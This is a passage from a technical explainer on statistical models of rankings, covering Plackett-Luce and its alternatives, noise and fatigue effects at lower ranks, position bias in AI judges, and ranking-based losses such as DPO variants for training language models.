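The NASCAR figures are harder to interpret. Most races had about 36 finishers, and guessing the order of 36 known finishers at random would score about 96, better than the Plackett-Luce model's 113. This suggests the models also had to predict which of the 74 drivers would finish, because the likelihood counts everyone missing from a list as beaten. Some of the gain may therefore come from predicting who took part rather than who was faster.

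Ragain and Ugander also tried removing losers instead of winners. With fixed worths, this improved the sushi score slightly, from 14.24 to 14.13, but made the election scores worse. On all four datasets, the direction of removal mattered less than allowing context effects.

### Correlated utilities

Another solution is to let similar options share some of their noise. In nested logit, the analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, whose members have correlated Gumbel noise. A nest's chance of supplying the winner is proportional to

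(sum of w_k^(1/λ) over the options k in the nest)^λ

and within the nest, option i wins with a chance proportional to w_i^(1/λ). The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the noise is independent and Luce's rule returns. As λ approaches 0, a nest of equally good options counts as one option. For λ = 0.5, the correlation within a nest is 0.75.

As with other kinds of noise, we can apply this rule afresh at each stage or draw the utilities once and sort them. Put B and B′ in one nest and A in another, with equal worths:

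| λ | A wins from all three | B′ comes second after B, fresh choices | B′ comes second after B, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 50% | 71% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only the one-draw version corrects the whole ranking. When B has high utility, B′ probably does too, so B's win is evidence for B′.

The one-draw version is generally not L-decomposable, meaning that it breaks Luce's ranking postulate, because the order of the options already ranked can affect the order of those that remain. Suppose A and A′ are similar, as are B and B′, and that A and B take the first two places. A′ is then more likely to beat B′ if A came first than if B did.

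Fresh choices satisfy the postulate and take less computation. Ragain and Ugander show that if a group of options meets a related condition, which they call nested IIA, the order of those options among themselves follows the same winner-removal rule wherever they land in the full ranking. An analyst could then study the order of one party's candidates separately from the rest of the ballot. Both the Markov chain and contextual repeated selection can satisfy the condition, for instance when every member of the group interacts in the same way with options outside it.

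With correlated normal noise, analysts don't have to choose the nests in advance. If the noise for B and B′ has a correlation of 0.75 and all three options have equal means and variances, A wins 42% of the time, almost the same as under nested logit. But with ten options, the model has 44 free parameters for the variances and correlations, plus nine for the means. The probability of one full ranking is a nine-dimensional integral, which analysts usually have to estimate by simulation.

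### The Mallows model

The Mallows model has no worths, only a central order and a number θ that measures how closely people agree with it. If a ranking reverses d pairs, a count known as Kendall's distance, its probability is

P(ranking) = exp(−θd) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, with the central order A, B, C and each reversal halving the probability, θ is log 2. The central order then has probability 0.381, the two rankings with one reversal have 0.190 each, the two with two reversals have 0.095 each, and C, B, A has 0.048.

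The Mallows model violates the choice axiom but still doesn't solve the duplicate problem. If the central order is B, B′, A, the ranking B, A, B′ has one reversal and A, B, B′ has two. The model therefore makes B, A, B′ more likely than A, B, B′, even though A never comes between the copies in Debreu's population. Other central orders fail in a similar way, because the model's probabilities always peak at a single order, while Debreu's population has one group that puts A first and another that puts A last.

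Fitting θ is easy once we know the central order. Finding the best central order is NP-hard even for four rankings, so no known method is fast for every long list. Seshadri and colleagues used a quick approximation that builds the order from the top.

Their Mallows results are probably poor mainly because of how the model was fitted. Setting θ to zero, which makes all rankings equally likely, would have scored 15.10 on the sushi data instead of 22.23. A properly chosen θ can't do worse than this on the training data, and with thousands of rankings it should do about as well on new ones. The comparison is therefore not good evidence against the Mallows model, even though a single θ is a crude description of most people's tastes.

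### What each alternative costs

The table compares the models for full rankings of ten options:

| Model | L-decomposable? | Free numbers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | Yes | 9 | Can't represent similarity |
| Nested logit, fresh choices | Yes | 9, plus one for each nest of two or more | Choosing the nests |
| Contextual repeated selection, full | Yes | 89 | Needs many rankings |
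| Markov chain | Yes | 89 | A new long-run distribution for every choice set |
| Mallows | Yes | 1, plus the central order | Finding the central order |
| Correlated normal noise, one draw | Generally no | 53 | A nine-dimensional integral for each ranking |

These counts assume that the same ten options appear in many rankings. AI responses usually appear in only one, so a separate shift for every pair would be impossible to estimate. A contextual reward model would have to compute the shifts from the text of the responses, as an ordinary reward model computes the scores. It would also have to take the whole list as input, because each response's score would depend on the other responses in the list.

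## What happens when lower ranks are noisier or the rankers disagree?

The Plackett-Luce model uses the same worths at every stage of a ranking. If the model is right, scores estimated from first choices should match scores estimated from the lower places, apart from sampling error. In many surveys, the scores from the lower places lie closer together, as if people ordered their less favoured options carelessly. Fatigue is one explanation, but careful rankers produce the same pattern if their noise isn't Gumbel or if they have different tastes.

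### Tests of the exploded logit

Economists usually call the model the rank-ordered logit, and market researchers call it the exploded logit because it splits one ranking into several choices. The manual for the statistics program Stata gives both names alongside Plackett-Luce. Beggs, Cardell and Hausman introduced the model to economics in 1981, using people's rankings of hypothetical cars to study potential demand for electric vehicles. In such work, economists usually want to know how much weight people give to each feature of the options.

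A year later, Chapman and Staelin tested whether the weights stay the same at every stage of the ranking. Yan and Yoo (2014) describe the test in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*. The analyst fits the rankings twice, once with one set of weights for all stages and once with separate weights for each stage. The second fit is always at least as good, and if it is better by more than chance would explain, the weights differ between stages. Chapman and Staelin noted that each extra place makes the estimates more precise but that the lower places may be close to random, so they suggested keeping only the top places whose weights agree.

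Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight cell-phone options and found that the weights shrank towards zero as they included more places. They proposed a model in which the weights keep their proportions but their overall size can change from stage to stage. At stage m,

P(i wins from S) = w_i^σ_m / (sum of w_k^σ_m over every option k in S)

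with σ₁ fixed at 1. Raising the worths to the power σ_m multiplies the scores by σ_m. If σ₂ is 0.5, differences in score count half as much in the contest for second place, which has the same effect as doubling the noise. In the running example, B then beats C with probability √3 / (√3 + √2), or 0.55, after A has won. The Plackett-Luce model gives 0.60. At σ₂ = 0, second place would be a coin toss.

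Not every survey shows this shrinkage. In *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, Allison and Christakis (1994) asked 475 doctors to rank eight forms of life support by how likely they were to withdraw each one. The scores from the first four places clearly differed from those from the rest (p < 0.0001). Carelessness should pull all the scores closer together, but their standard deviation fell only from 0.810 to 0.767. A simpler explanation was that antibiotics did better in the later stages than in the earlier ones. Allison and Christakis saw little danger in keeping all the places, since treating the later ones as ties would have discarded a lot of information.

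### Fatigue or the wrong noise?

Yan and Yoo tested the fatigue explanation by simulating people who never tire. Each simulated person draws one utility for each of three options and sorts them without error. The true scores were 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the researchers generated 10,000 datasets for each kind of noise. These are the average results with 500 rankers per dataset:

| Noise | Estimated σ₂ | Datasets in which the test found a difference between stages |
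|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1.01 | 5% |
| Normal | 0.67 | 78% |
| Mixture of two normals | 0.46 | almost 100% |

The 5% in the first row is the test's allowed false-alarm rate. With normal noise, an economist would usually have concluded that people ordered their second and third choices less carefully than their first, even though they had ordered them all with equal care. With five options and normal noise, the estimated powers fell from 1 to 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63.

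The running example shows the same effect. With one draw of normal noise per option, the odds of B over C for first place are 0.299 to 0.184, or 1.63 to 1. Once A has won, the odds of B over C for second place are 0.301 to 0.216, or 1.39 to 1. The log of the second odds is 68% of the log of the first, so σ₂ would be about 0.68. As before, a win by A lowers our estimate of the stronger loser, B, more than our estimate of C.

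Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings also distorts its predictions of first choices. In the normal case, the three options are ranked first 68.6%, 24.7% and 6.7% of the time, but the fitted model gives 66.7%, 24.0% and 9.3%. With enough data, a fit to first choices alone matches the true shares exactly. But its estimates vary much more between samples, so with few rankers, fitting to full rankings may still be better.

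In *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a model with normal noise, which accounts for how the earlier places affect the later ones, and they add a separate scale for each stage. Any shrinkage that remains is better evidence of fatigue, provided the noise is normal. The last row of the table suggests that this condition matters, since another noise distribution can cause more shrinkage than the normal does.

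### Harville's formula at the racetrack

Horse races are a useful check because there is no judge to get tired. In 1973, Harville proposed a formula for the chance that horse i finishes first and horse j second:

P(i first, j second) = p_i × p_j / (1 − p_i)

where p_i is the chance that horse i wins. This is the Plackett-Luce model with the winning chances as worths. Bettors can estimate those chances from the share of the money on each horse, then use the formula to price bets on the first two or three places.

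*Probability and Statistical Models for Racing* (Lo and Bacon-Shone, 2008) reports that Harville's formula was systematically biased in Hong Kong and that Henery's model, which assumes normally distributed running times, fitted clearly better. The result was similar at Meadowlands, a track in the United States. In Japan, a gamma model with a shape parameter of 4 fitted better than both.

Under normal noise, a favourite that fails to win is less likely to come second than Harville's formula implies. In the running example, A comes second 31% of the time with normal noise, while the formula gives 34% from the same winning chances. Lo and Bacon-Shone approximate the normal and gamma models without computing their integrals, by raising the winning chances to one power for second place and another for third. Hausman and Ruud used the same formula for less reliable rankings, whereas in racing it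 approximates the effect of a different distribution of running times.

The racing results make it more plausible that the wrong noise distribution explains much of the shrinkage in surveys, but they don't prove it. A jockey may ease off once a horse has no chance of winning, which would make the lower places noisier for a reason unrelated to the shape of the noise. Weaker horses may also be less consistent. When Lo and Bacon-Shone allowed for this in 400 Hong Kong races, the fit improved slightly, with a p-value of 0.06.

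The winning chances may also be wrong, because bettors in the United States and Japan put too little money on favourites, though Lo and Bacon-Shone found no such bias in Hong Kong. A better fit also doesn't always bring higher returns. The normal and gamma models gave higher long-term returns at some tracks, but Harville's formula did slightly better in one small dataset for a particular type of bet.

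### Dropping or scaling the lower places

The simplest remedy is to stop the likelihood after the top m places. This protects the estimates from whatever goes wrong further down, but it also discards any information there. If a stage has power σ, its Fisher information about the scores is σ² times what it would otherwise be. Suppose that people rank four evenly matched options, with a power of 0.5 at the second and third stages. The ranking then carries

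0.75 + 0.25 × (0.67 + 0.50) = 1.04

units of information, which is worth about 2.1 separate pairs instead of the usual 3.8. The first choice alone is worth 1.5 pairs. So even when the lower places are twice as noisy, they still add something, and an analyst who knows the powers should keep them. Usually the analyst has to estimate the powers from the same data, which uses up some of the gain.

Stage-specific powers also have a drawback. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the order of any subset of options follows the same worths, but this is not true when σ₂ = 0.5. In the running example, A finishes ahead of B in 61.3% of rankings but wins 62.5% of direct choices between them. The difference is small here, but it means that an analyst must track the stage of each choice when dropping an option or combining rankings of different lengths.

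A single power for each stage also treats everyone as equally careless. *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking* (van Dijk, Fok and Paap, 2007) instead divides people into hidden groups with different abilities to rank, and estimates who belongs to which group from the rankings. The published version, *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* (Fok, Paap and van Dijk, 2012), reports that this avoids the bias from people who cannot rank everything, and that it gives more precise estimates than first choices alone if at least some people can rank more than one option.

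It may be hard to tell from the data which remedy is right. Suppose half the people in the running example rank all three options properly, while the other half pick a winner and order the rest at random. After A wins, B beats C with probability (0.60 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.55, the same as when a power of 0.5 applies to everyone. The two models' probabilities differ by at most 0.002 for any of the six rankings.

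### When groups have different tastes

Carelessness isn't needed for any of this. Suppose a population has two equal groups. The first has worths of 8, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, and the second has worths of 1, 8 and 1. Each group follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Overall, A and B each win 45% of first choices and C wins 10%. If the whole population followed the model with those worths, B would come second after A in

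0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%

of cases. The true figure is 54%. Eight-ninths of the people who rank A first belong to the first group, which has no preference between B and C. The rest belong to the second group and nearly always put B next:

8/9 × 1/2 + 1/9 × 8/9 = 0.54

Fitting a single Plackett-Luce model to the full rankings gives worths of about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so the model predicts that C will win twice as often as it does.

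An economist might instead keep the first-choice shares as worths and estimate a power for the second stage. With σ₂ = 0.115, this reproduces the probabilities of all six rankings exactly. The economist might then conclude that people barely think about second place, although they all rank as carefully at the second stage as at the first. Even unlimited rankings of these three options could not distinguish careless second choices from differences between people. Allison and Christakis mention in a footnote that such differences can make early and late stages appear to differ, and this example is an extreme case.

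Other data could distinguish the two explanations. If we offer people only B and C, they make just a first-stage choice, so fatigue at lower ranks has no effect. A single population with those worths would pick B 82% of the time. In the mixed population, the first group picks B half the time and the second group 89% of the time, which averages 69%. Asking the same people to rank the options again would also help, since the first group would keep putting A first and the second group would keep putting B first.

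### Fitting a mixture of Plackett-Luce models

If the groups are unknown, we can estimate them along with their worths. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models gives each ranking the probability

P(ranking) = π₁ × P₁(ranking) + π₂ × P₂(ranking) + …

where π_g is the share of people in group g and P_g is the Plackett-Luce probability with that group's worths.

The usual way to fit a mixture is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each ranking came from each group. In the example, the first group produces the ranking A, B, C with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.089, so someone who gives this ranking belongs to the first group with probability 0.82. For A, C, B, this probability is 0.97, because the second group rarely puts B last.

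The second step updates the groups' sizes and worths. Each ranking counts towards each group in proportion to those probabilities, and any method for an ordinary Plackett-Luce model, such as Hunter's MM algorithm, can then estimate the worths. Repeating the two steps never lowers the likelihood, but the log-likelihood of a mixture isn't concave, so the procedure can stop at a local peak. Analysts usually run it from several starting points for this reason. Adding a group never worsens the best fit to the data, so analysts choose the number of groups by penalizing extra parameters or testing the model on new rankings. The PLMIX software fits Bayesian versions of these mixtures.

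A mixture is identifiable if only one set of groups, ignoring their order, could produce its ranking probabilities. First choices from a single choice set cannot identify a mixture, because they show only each item's average share across the groups. In the example, a single group with worths of 45, 45 and 10 would produce the same first-choice shares as the two real groups.

Full rankings contain more information, but three options are still too few to identify two groups. Two groups have two free worths each and one free share, which makes five unknowns, and the rankings of three options also have five free probabilities. With four options, there are seven unknowns and 23 free probabilities. In 2016, Zhao, Piech and Xia proved that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer options, and that four options are enough for two groups. The number of groups that can be identified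 for almost all values of the worths grows very quickly with the number of options. In practice, the limit is usually the amount of data, since separating similar groups may take a huge number of rankings.

### Do AI judges give better rankings?

An AI judge can rank images for a robot without getting tired, as in the experiment by Katkuri and colleagues. But its ranking may depend on the order in which it receives the options, and the Plackett-Luce likelihood doesn't account for this order.

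In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small open language models lists of 25 films or books to rank for a user. They shuffled each list 20 times. The models always gave the same ranking for the same input, so any change came from the order of the list. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.58 and 0.70. This means that the rankings from two shuffles of the same list put roughly 15% to 21% of pairs in opposite orders.

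One method the researchers tested follows Plackett's description of a ranking almost literally. The model picks a winner, the researchers remove it and shuffle the rest, and the model picks again. This raised Kendall's tau to between 0.76 and 0.83, but it took 25 passes through the model for each ranking. Combining rankings from three separate shuffles gave about two-thirds of the improvement in three passes. Neither method made the recommendations much more accurate, even though both made the rankings more consistent.

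Newer models differ widely. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, published on 30 November 2026, Gruber tested decision models, which write no text and return a probability for each possible answer. Gruber gave each model a search query with up to 100 passages, asked which passage was the most relevant, and sorted the passages by their probabilities. The table shows the quality of the top ten passages, from 0 to 1, for searches about scientific claims. The search engine's own order scored 0.679.

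| Model | Passages in the search engine's order | Passages shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |

The two Perplexity models look as good as Gemini in the first column, but part of their score came from the search engine. Across all 35 of Gruber's test sets, shuffling lowered the score of Perplexity Decider v1.3 by only about 0.015 on average, so the scientific claims were a harder case than most.

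Much of the problem comes from the form of the question. When Gruber asked a yes-or-no question about each passage separately, Perplexity Decider v1.2 scored 0.800 and Drex Max 0.793. Both could judge relevance well but had trouble choosing among 100 passages at once. Asking for a single winner also produces a poor full ranking, because a few options take most of the probability and the rest get almost equal values near zero. GPT-6 Luna rounds its probabilities so heavily that it gave 100 passages only four or five different scores.

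Gruber considers it harmless for a ranking to depend on the order of the input list when the list comes from a good search engine, because that order is mostly right. This dependence is more of a problem when the rankings are used to estimate worths, because options near the top of the list would get higher estimates just for their position. Shuffling the list before each ranking spreads this advantage evenly across the options, but turns the bias into extra noise.

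*OSCAR* (2026), which presents a method for correcting such effects in paired comparisons, shows that leaving position out of the model makes a judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. For example, suppose that A's score is 1 higher than B's and that being shown first adds 1 to a response's score. The judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when B does. The average is 69%, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. Human rankers can also seem careless because the model omits something that affects their choices.

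Averaging over several orders helps, but the choice of orders matters. A common method is to rotate the list, so that A, B, C becomes B, C, A and then C, A, B, and every option appears once in each position. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, point out that this does not remove one kind of order effect. In the three rotations, A comes before B twice, B comes before C twice, and C comes before A twice. If A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A, the effect is the same in every rotation, so it doesn't average out. Adding the three reversed lists cancels it.

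With six options, Yuan and Yuan get the same benefit from six orders, arranged so that each pair of options appears equally often in both orders and equally often side by side. On six-option exam questions, rotation left 13.5% of the variance due to order in the averaged answers of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, while the balanced orders left 5.2%. The balanced orders also worked best for all five AI judges that compared four responses at a time. Checking for order effects with the same rotations would miss the remaining problem, because all the rotations share it.

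Averaging an AI judge's rankings over different orders of the list can't make that one judge represent a divided population. A judge with exactly the tastes of the first group in the earlier example would put A first 80% of the time however the list was ordered, although only 45% of the population would put A first.

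## How is the ranking likelihood used to train language models?

Developers can train a separate reward model on rankings and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Alternatively, they can skip the reward model and calculate each response's score from the probability the language model assigns to it. Most of the work described here takes the second approach. The Plackett-Luce likelihood is the same in both cases, apart from where the scores come from.

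### The reward-model loss

To learn from whole rankings, a reward model can use the Plackett-Luce loss, which has one softmax term for each stage.

Suppose a reward model currently gives responses A, B and C the scores from the running example, 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69, and a person ranks them B, A, C. The loss is again 1.54. Its slope in each score is the number of stages the model expected the response to win minus the number it won:

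| Response | Chance of winning stage 1 | Chance of winning stage 2 | Expected wins | Actual wins | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30 | already removed | 0.30 | 1 | −0.70 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 1 | +0.21 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0 | +0.49 |

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope. A step of half the slope would raise B's score to 1.45 and lower A's to 1.50 and C's to 0.45. The probability of the observed ranking would rise from 0.21 to 0.31, and the loss would fall to 1.18. A's score falls even though A came second, because the original scores predicted a higher placing for it.

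Xia and colleagues used this loss in 2008, under the name ListMLE, to train search engines to order documents. In an early use for language models, the developers of Starling-7B, an open chatbot from 2023, trained its reward model on rankings with a K-wise Plackett-Luce loss. Lambert writes that developers have modified the usual pairwise loss in many ways, but that no variant has become standard.

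### Direct Preference Optimization for rankings

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, is best known in its pairwise form, but the paper also derives a version for rankings.

The derivation starts from the usual goal of training with a reward model, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training. For a prompt x, the aim is to maximise the average of

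r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over the responses y that the trained model writes. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

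r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this reward into the goal shows that π* is the best model. The goal becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]. That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every response the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, and a ranking compares responses to the same prompt. If s_i stands for β log[π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)], then at every stage

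exp(s_i + β log Z(x)) / (sum of exp(s_k + β log Z(x))) = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_k))

with both sums over the responses still on offer. The unknown term multiplies every worth by the same factor, which never affects a Plackett-Luce probability. The loss for a ranking is therefore the reward-model loss with s in place of the reward. With K = 2, it is ordinary DPO.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every score is zero and all rankings are equally likely. For three responses, the loss starts at log 6, or 1.79. To reach odds of 5 to 3 between two responses when β is 0.1, training has to multiply the probability of one relative to the other by (5/3)¹⁰, or about 165. Over a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), this averages only about a 2.6% increase per token.

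The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it can fall even while the top-ranked response becomes less probable, as long as the scores of the other responses fall further.

Rafailov and colleagues used pairs rather than full rankings in their experiment on film reviews. They sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 openings, then split each set into six pairs. Later work often uses only the first stage of the ranking likelihood, the choice of the winner. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, takes one good response and several bad ones and trains on the probability that the good one wins. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) shows that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group, optimises a bound on a winner-choice likelihood.

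### Preference Ranking Optimization

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, reached the same product of stages from a different starting point. They began with a loss that contrasts one good response with several bad ones, then applied it repeatedly, dropping the best remaining response each time. They noted only afterwards that the result closely resembled the Plackett-Luce model.

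PRO has no reference model and scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. This makes the same odds much harder to reach than under DPO. For two responses of 200 tokens each, odds of 5 to 3 require their total log-probabilities to differ by 102, compared with 5.1 under DPO with β at 0.1. PRO also adds an ordinary training term that makes the top response more probable, so the model can't improve just by making the other responses less likely. The weight on this term rises from 0.05 for pairs to 0.2 for rankings of three.

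An optional refinement uses the gaps between a reward model's scores. It is meant to penalize a response only slightly if it was almost as good as the winner, and more if it was much worse.

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on a dataset in which people had compared two responses. They then added a third response from another model, Alpaca or ChatGPT, and had a reward model rank all three. A different reward model evaluated the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

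| Training data | Reinforcement learning | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses | 48.9 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Plus one from Alpaca | 57.3 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Plus one from ChatGPT | 58.7 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

PRO did best with pairs and with ChatGPT's responses, but DPO did slightly better with Alpaca's. Replacing Alpaca's responses with ChatGPT's raised PRO's result by 9.3 points, more than twice the largest difference between PRO and DPO in the table. ChatGPT scored 68.5, so the small model probably learned in part to imitate ChatGPT.

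### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) generalised DPO to other models of choice. Any model can replace Plackett-Luce if its probabilities depend on the responses only through their rewards and its likelihood is easy enough to optimise. They called the framework Ranked Choice Preference Optimization and tested two models within it.

The first is Plackett-Luce with DPO's scores, using one softmax for single-best feedback and k of them for top-k feedback.

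The alternative is a version of the Mallows model, which uses only the order of the scores and not the gaps between them. Tang and Feng chose a measure of distance between rankings that gives simple choice probabilities:

P(y wins from S) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(|S| − 1))

Here |S| is the number of responses in S, d is how many of them belong above y, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the judges vary. With four responses and φ = 0.5, the best wins 53% of the time, and the others win 27%, 13% and 7% of the time. These percentages are the same however close the four responses are in quality.

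The single-best loss is therefore −log φ times the number of responses that score above the chosen one. For top-2 feedback on four responses, the loss increases by 3 units if the runner-up outscores the winner, and by 1 unit for each unranked response that outscores the runner-up. Gradient methods can't work with counts, so Tang and Feng replace each one with a smooth S-shaped curve. They estimate φ separately for each prompt.

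The smoothed Mallows loss differs from DPO's loss when a label contradicts the model. Suppose a judge prefers a response that currently scores 4 below its rival. The slope of DPO's loss there is 98% of its maximum, while the slope of the Mallows loss is only 7% of its maximum. The smaller slope reduces the effect of wrong labels, but it also slows the correction of the model's own worst mistakes.

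Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several responses to each prompt, judged by a Skywork reward model. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical ones. GPT-4.1-mini compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the table shows how often the trained models won. The length-controlled column adjusts for GPT-4.1-mini's tendency to favour long answers.

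| Training method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO, pairs | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| SimPO, pairs | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Plackett-Luce, single best | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Mallows, single best | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Plackett-Luce, top 2 | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
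| Mallows, top 2 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

SimPO is a pairwise method that scores responses by their average log-probability, as PRO does.

Tang and Feng's best method, Mallows with top-2 feedback, beats DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.7 points when the benchmark controls for length. Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval therefore seems to come from longer answers. Tang and Feng emphasise a lead of 19.5 points over the strongest method outside their framework, but that comparison excludes DPO and SimPO, which they count as part of the framework.

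Recording second place did little to improve results with the Plackett-Luce loss. When responses are evenly matched, a top-2 ranking carries almost twice the information of a single winner, yet two of the three results fell slightly and the third barely rose. Training only on pairs with the Mallows loss gave better results on two of the three measures than training on top-2 rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss. Tang and Feng stopped at the top two because they expected errors in the lower places to offset the extra information.

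On a second model, Gemma-2-9B-it, Mallows with top-2 feedback scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval (59.8% to 56.1%) but lower after the length adjustment (55.6% to 58.0%). On Arena-Hard, it led by one point, well within the margin of error.

### Ranked f-divergence alignment

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, train a language model on rankings without modelling the probability of a ranking. They build two collections of responses from the rankings, one weighted towards the top places and the other towards the bottom, and the model learns to tell the two apart. Each choice of f-divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, gives a different loss.

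One version uses total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference between two distributions. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be DPO's scores for three responses in ranked order, and let σ be the logistic function. With the weights that Haldar and colleagues chose, the loss is proportional to

−0.67 σ(s₁) − 0.11 σ(s₂) + 0.78 σ(s₃)

At the start of training, when all scores are zero, minimizing this loss raises the first two scores and lowers the third by amounts in the ratio 0.67 to 0.11 to 0.78. The ratio for the Plackett-Luce loss is almost the same, at 0.67 to 0.17 to 0.83. The two losses behave differently as training continues. This loss has a separate term for each response, so adding the same amount to every score changes it. The logistic curve also flattens at both ends, so responses with extreme scores have little influence, much as in the Mallows loss.

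Haldar and colleagues prove that the best possible solution never reverses the true order of the responses' scores. The proof assumes that each ranking sorts the responses by a fixed utility without error.

For their experiments, five models of varying ability answered each prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored the answers. The researchers kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighbouring scores. They trained base models, which had never learned to follow instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model's answers with those of its own base model. These are the shares that the trained model won:

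| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 81% | 66% | 95% | 55% |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | 70% | 69% | 88% | 51% |
| Mallows | 59% | 62% | 83% | 51% |
| Plackett-Luce | 57% | 51% | 69% | 49% |

Plackett-Luce came last for all four models. The models were trained on the same kind of rankings with every loss, so the experiment gives fairly direct evidence that the choice of loss matters. On Llama 8B, Plackett-Luce didn't improve on the untrained model, which suggests that its training settings may have been poor, so the gap may be a different size in other set-ups.

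Haldar and colleagues also compared the Plackett-Luce loss with pairwise DPO for the same number of training steps. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well each model's probabilities reproduced the reward model's order. On the smallest Qwen model, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after DPO, 0.113 after Plackett-Luce and 0.165 after training with the reverse Kullback-Leibler loss. The amount of training data may have differed, though. A ranking of five responses contains ten pairs, so if each step used the same number of examples, the pairwise model was trained on fewer responses.

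### Guarding against wrong rankings

Instead of replacing the Plackett-Luce likelihood, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, add a safeguard to it. They assume that the recorded ranking may be wrong with probability up to ρ, and they train against the worst case:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × (loss for the recorded ranking) + ρ × (largest loss for any ranking)

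The least likely ranking can be found without trying them all, because it lists the responses from lowest score to highest. The likelihood of every ranking has the same numerators, one for each response, so only the denominators differ. They are largest when the low-scoring responses are ranked first, because the high-scoring ones then remain in the sums for later positions.

In the running example, the worst ranking is C, B, A, with a loss of 2.59. If the recorded ranking is B, A, C and ρ is 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 1.54 + 0.1 × 2.59, or 1.65.

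The extra term penalises confident scores. For a pair, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1 − ρ, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.94 when ρ = 0.05. The ordinary loss, by contrast, always falls as the gap widens.

Wu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt and ratings from an AI model. They corrupted some training rankings by swapping the two closest neighbours or moving a lower response into first place. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B then ordered responses to new prompts, measured by Kendall's tau against clean rankings.

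| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong winner in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong winner in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

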